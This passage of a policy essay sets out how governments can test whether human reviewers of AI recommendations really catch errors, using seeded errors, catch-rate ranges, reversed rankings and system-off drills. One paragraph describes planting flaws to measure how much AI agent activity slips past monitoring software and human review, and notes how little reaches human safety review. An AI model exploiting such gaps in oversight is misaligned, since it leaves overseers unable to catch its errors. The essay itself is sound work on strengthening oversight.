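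Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. An agency can get round a ban on fully automated decisions by employing someone who approves everything. People who do use their discretion often reject good advice and accept bad advice. London police who checked matches from a facial recognition system accepted about three times as many as were correct. Explanations of the advice sometimes led people to trust it more when it was wrong. The underlying difficulty is that governments buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then rely on the same staff to catch its errors.

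He also objects that human oversight makes flawed software look safe enough to buy. It lets the agency blame the reviewer for the software's failures while praising the software when it works.

The evidence is mixed. Green himself cites a study of child-protection staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of their software's errors. In Michigan, an audit found that software accusing people of unemployment fraud was wrong in 93% of the cases it handled alone and 44% of those a person reviewed. Review seems to have helped a great deal, although the two sets of cases may have differed and nearly half of the reviewed accusations were still false.

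Most of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, so it is weaker evidence about value choices, such as how much hardship to impose on a port. But he reports that judges and law students who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk than they otherwise would have, apparently without realising it. Software can therefore change how people weigh competing aims as well as what they believe.

Green wants agencies to assume that oversight does not work until they have evidence that it does. Agencies would test the software with members of the public, then with the officials who would use it, and adopt it only if it improved their decisions. They would publish the results, get approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring afterwards. Results for secret targeting software would have to go to a cleared inspector instead. The expense is hard to justify for software that removes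 duplicate reports, but much easier to justify when a decision could bankrupt a firm or kill someone.

### What the person is there to do

To test a reviewer, we have to know what her job is. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons for including a person. She may be there to correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons, respect the dignity of those affected, or bear responsibility. She may also be there to slow the process down, help users deal with the software, keep a job from disappearing, or merely show that something was done about the risk.

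These jobs require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, but someone who explains a decision needs only to understand it. Someone whose only purpose is to take the blame needs no power at all, which is a good reason to make ministries write down what each reviewer is for.

The deputy minister has several of these jobs at once, so one test is not enough. Planting errors tests whether she catches mistakes, and reversing the recommendation tests whether she is the one choosing between competing aims. An interview tests whether she can give reasons, and switching off the system tests whether her staff could take over.

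### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure to collect. European and British regulators have warned that a decision may count as fully automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. That warning encourages offices to treat a high enough override rate as proof of real review.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A careful reviewer finds and rejects all 50. A careless one rejects 5% at random.

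| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 50 | 2.5 |
| Sound ones rejected | 0 | 47.5 |
| Wrong ones approved | 0 | 47.5 |

Both have an override rate of 5%, but the random reviewer makes 95 mistakes. The software would have made only 50 without her.

A falling rejection rate is just as ambiguous. If the supplier improves the software so that only ten recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the careful reviewer's rate drops from 5% to 1%, and she starts to look as if she approves recommendations without checking them. If her director insists on 5%, she has to reject 40 sound recommendations as well as the ten wrong ones.

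An office also needs to measure the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch and the share of sound ones that they reject. The second matters because doctors often dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, according to research described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. If the office counted only missed errors, a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

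### Seeded errors

An office seldom knows which of the AI's recommendations are wrong, but it can test reviewers by planting some that it knows are wrong. Airports already test screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A sanctions office could take an old file whose answer it knows, replace the company's owner with another man of the same name, and mix the file with sound ones. Reviewers should have their usual workload and deadlines during the test, because they may catch errors on a quiet afternoon that they would miss in a busy week.

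Where testers plant the error also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws across everything their AI agents do, then measure the share that gets past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. It estimates that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches a dedicated human safety review, so a test of the reviewers alone would miss almost all of that activity. In the ministry, testers could add an invented report to the nine thousand, saying that the coastguard crew acted without orders, and see whether it reached the deputy minister. If the filter discarded the report, she would have had no chance to catch the error.

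If reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, the catch rate is 75%. With so few errors, luck matters, so the office also needs a range. A standard formula for the range is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the catch rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives a range of about 63 to 84%. If the reviewers caught 180 of 240, the range would narrow to about 69 to 80%.

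An average can also hide a weakness. Suppose the 60 errors were of three kinds.

| Seeded error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person with the right name | 20 | 19 |
| Outdated record | 20 | 16 |
| Serious option missing from the memo | 20 | 10 |

These reviewers check the memo's contents well but often fail to notice what is missing. More training in checking names would barely improve their results. They need someone to add the missing options before the memo reaches them.

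### What catch rate is good enough

The answer depends on how many wrong recommendations arrive and how much harm each one does. If *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the catch rate, the number of wrong actions is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a sanctions office considers 400 listings a year and 5% are wrong. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors, the office sanctions five innocent parties a year, and the range of 63 to 84% means the true figure could be from three to seven. The minister should decide how many she will accept. If her limit is four, she needs a catch rate of 80%, and the bottom of the range should be at least that high. Her reviewers would have to catch 55 of the 60 seeded errors, so catching 45 is a clear failure. Four may still seem a lot, but officials can at least lift a mistaken listing.

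A strike can't be undone, so reviewers have to catch wrong targets beforehand. The invented targeting office received 100 nominations a day, ten of them wrong. Reviewers who caught 75% of the errors would let through 75 wrong targets in 30 days, and even reviewers who caught 99% would let through three. A 99% catch rate would also be hard to prove. Reviewers would have to catch about 300 seeded errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that their rate was at least 99%. Catching 60 out of 60 would only show, with the same confidence, that it was at least 95%.

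Review alone therefore can't make such an office safe. The office also has to reduce the number of wrong nominations before they reach the reviewers. If reviewers approve a school or hospital that was planted as a test, the office should stop approvals until somebody finds out why.

### Decisions with and without the AI

An office can also test this by giving some officials a set of files with the AI's advice and others the same files without it. The same official can do both only if she has weeks in between to forget the files. If the two groups decide differently, the advice is affecting decisions, and where the right answer is known, the office can see whether it improves them.

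Such tests often show that AI helps people on average but makes their judgements worse when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in video games. AI generally improved their accuracy, but in cases where the AI was wrong, they were right 20% of the time with its help and 32% without it.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the test does not show how radiologists would use a more reliable product.

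In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that got steadily worse at classifying heart sounds. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, the AI's reliability fell from 90% to zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only six mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Half had recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, but they were less accurate than the others in the final stage (52% against 65%). This was a small laboratory study with an unusually abrupt failure, but it is a reason to test the rule that officials should write down their own judgement first, rather than assume it works.

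If the two groups make the same decisions, the result is harder to interpret, because the officials may have thought for themselves or the AI's advice may have contained nothing new to them. When a choice depends on values, the test can show that the AI changed people's decisions but not whether it changed them for the better.

### The same case with the recommendation reversed

The deputy minister would have signed whichever option ranked first. To find out whether other officials would too, testers can give 40 of them the same invented case and evidence. The software ranks the asset freeze first for 20 officials, and ranks a telephone call first and the freeze last for the other 20. If 18 of the first group choose the freeze and only six of the second do, the ranking has shifted the share choosing it by 60 percentage points.

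This is the most useful test for decisions about values, because nobody needs to know the right answer. It is less useful for questions of fact, where officials have good reason to be influenced by a system with a strong record. Testers should use it only on invented cases, since reversing a real recommendation could lead officials to make a mistake.

In a related experiment, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) gave about 1,300 teachers in Greece identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They separately varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Teachers left harsh scores 22% further from the fair mark when the label named an AI, but The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports no significant difference for lenient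 scores. Tests of sanctions decisions should therefore include both wrongly accused firms and wrongly cleared ones.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would follow a discriminatory AI less often than a fair one. They followed both equally often. If reviewers follow a good system and a bad one equally often, the quality of the decisions depends on the system alone.

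### Time, reasons and a day without the system

Software can log how long each review takes. Someone who has not seen the times should rate the files for difficulty, so that the office can check whether harder files took longer. If every file took about 20 seconds, nobody was studying the hard ones. Longer times prove less, because a reviewer may have left a file open while doing something else.

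Soon after the official signs, and with the memo closed, an interviewer can ask her why she chose this option, what the best alternative was, and what would have changed her mind. If she can't name a serious alternative, she probably didn't consider one. A good answer is weaker evidence that she really decided, because articulate people can invent reasons afterwards.

*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) suggests that interviews are also poor at revealing how much officials rely on AI. Signed statements have the same weakness. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a reviewer should be able to say honestly that she is responsible for the output and will accept the blame if it is wrong. This may make her more careful, but it does not show that she found any errors.

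The last test is a crisis exercise with the system switched off. Staff assemble the evidence, draft options and brief the minister without it. The exercise shows whether they can still do this, and whether they know what switching off involves. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed some safeguards, as Crootof and colleagues describe. The crew then transferred steering control without realising it, and ten sailors died in a collision. An exercise in harbour might have exposed the problem. Such an exercise would not show how people behave when frightened, or how far they defer to the system when it is on.

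### What the tests can miss

Reviewers who know they are being tested will look harder. Telling them that tests take place, but not which files are false, is fair and may keep them alert. They will probably still catch a larger share of errors than in normal work, particularly if the test contains more errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for targets in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Seeded errors should therefore be about as rare as real ones, so a small office may need two or three years to plant 60 of them.

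Testers can plant only the mistakes they think of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors in patterns that people do not detect by reviewing the output. Testers should therefore add each real error that is found to the next round of tests.

Crises are too rare to provide a large sample. A government that faces one a year would need 60 years to observe 60, and no two would be alike. Exercises can provide some of the missing evidence, but a good record in exercises does not justify a precise claim about a real crisis.

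Seeding can also be dangerous, because if a reviewer misses a false target in a live system, someone may bomb it. Military testers should use a separate copy of the system that cannot send orders. A sanctions office can plant errors among its real files if an official outside the review team holds a list of the planted errors and checks every name against it before publication.

Skill declines over years, so a passing test result soon goes out of date. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

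The type of assistance may matter too. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. New staff may never learn to judge a file if software does the junior work through which their seniors learned. An office can slow the decline in skill by having everyone handle some files without AI each month and repeating the tests every year.

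### Signs that approval has become a formality

Most warning signs have possible innocent explanations, which an inspector should check before drawing conclusions.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Officials follow the ranking even when testers reverse it | The options were almost equally good |
| Hard files take no longer than easy ones | Reviewers study the hard files outside the system |
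| Nobody has refused a recommendation for months | The software is very accurate, or analysts remove bad files earlier |
| Written reasons repeat the software's wording | Lawyers require standard phrases |
| Officials cannot name the best alternative | The law allowed only one response |
| Refusing takes far more work than approving | Refusals raise more legal questions |
| Work stops when the system is down | The records exist only inside it |

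The first sign is the most serious. When several appear together, the innocent explanations become less plausible.

### What to do when reviewers fail

The ministry should set the pass mark before the test, because an office that sees a bad result first will find reasons to excuse it. Somebody outside the office that bought the software should run the test and report to the minister. In *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asks organisations to set the sample size, target accuracy and tolerance in a test plan, and to report the results to senior managers.

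Punishing reviewers who fail a test is usually the wrong response because, as *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out, many failures are outside their control. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether her intervention works. Testers can find out which of these is missing by giving reviewers more time, better evidence or an easier way to refuse, then repeating the test.

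If reviewers catch far more errors when they have more time, the ministry should cut the number of files they review. If extra time makes little difference, it should narrow what the software does, for example by having it find and translate documents but no longer rank the options. If officials still decide worse with the software than without it, the ministry should withdraw it.

The tests may also show that the reviewer makes the results less accurate. If software identifies company owners more accurately alone than with an analyst who keeps overruling it, the ministry should consider letting the software do that step and checking samples of its work.

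An institution can stop using AI only if its staff can still do the work. A ministry that has lost its sanctions analysts cannot switch off the software immediately without abandoning its caseload. It would first have to stop accepting new AI-generated nominations, then rebuild the team using the existing files, leaving some targets alone in the meantime.
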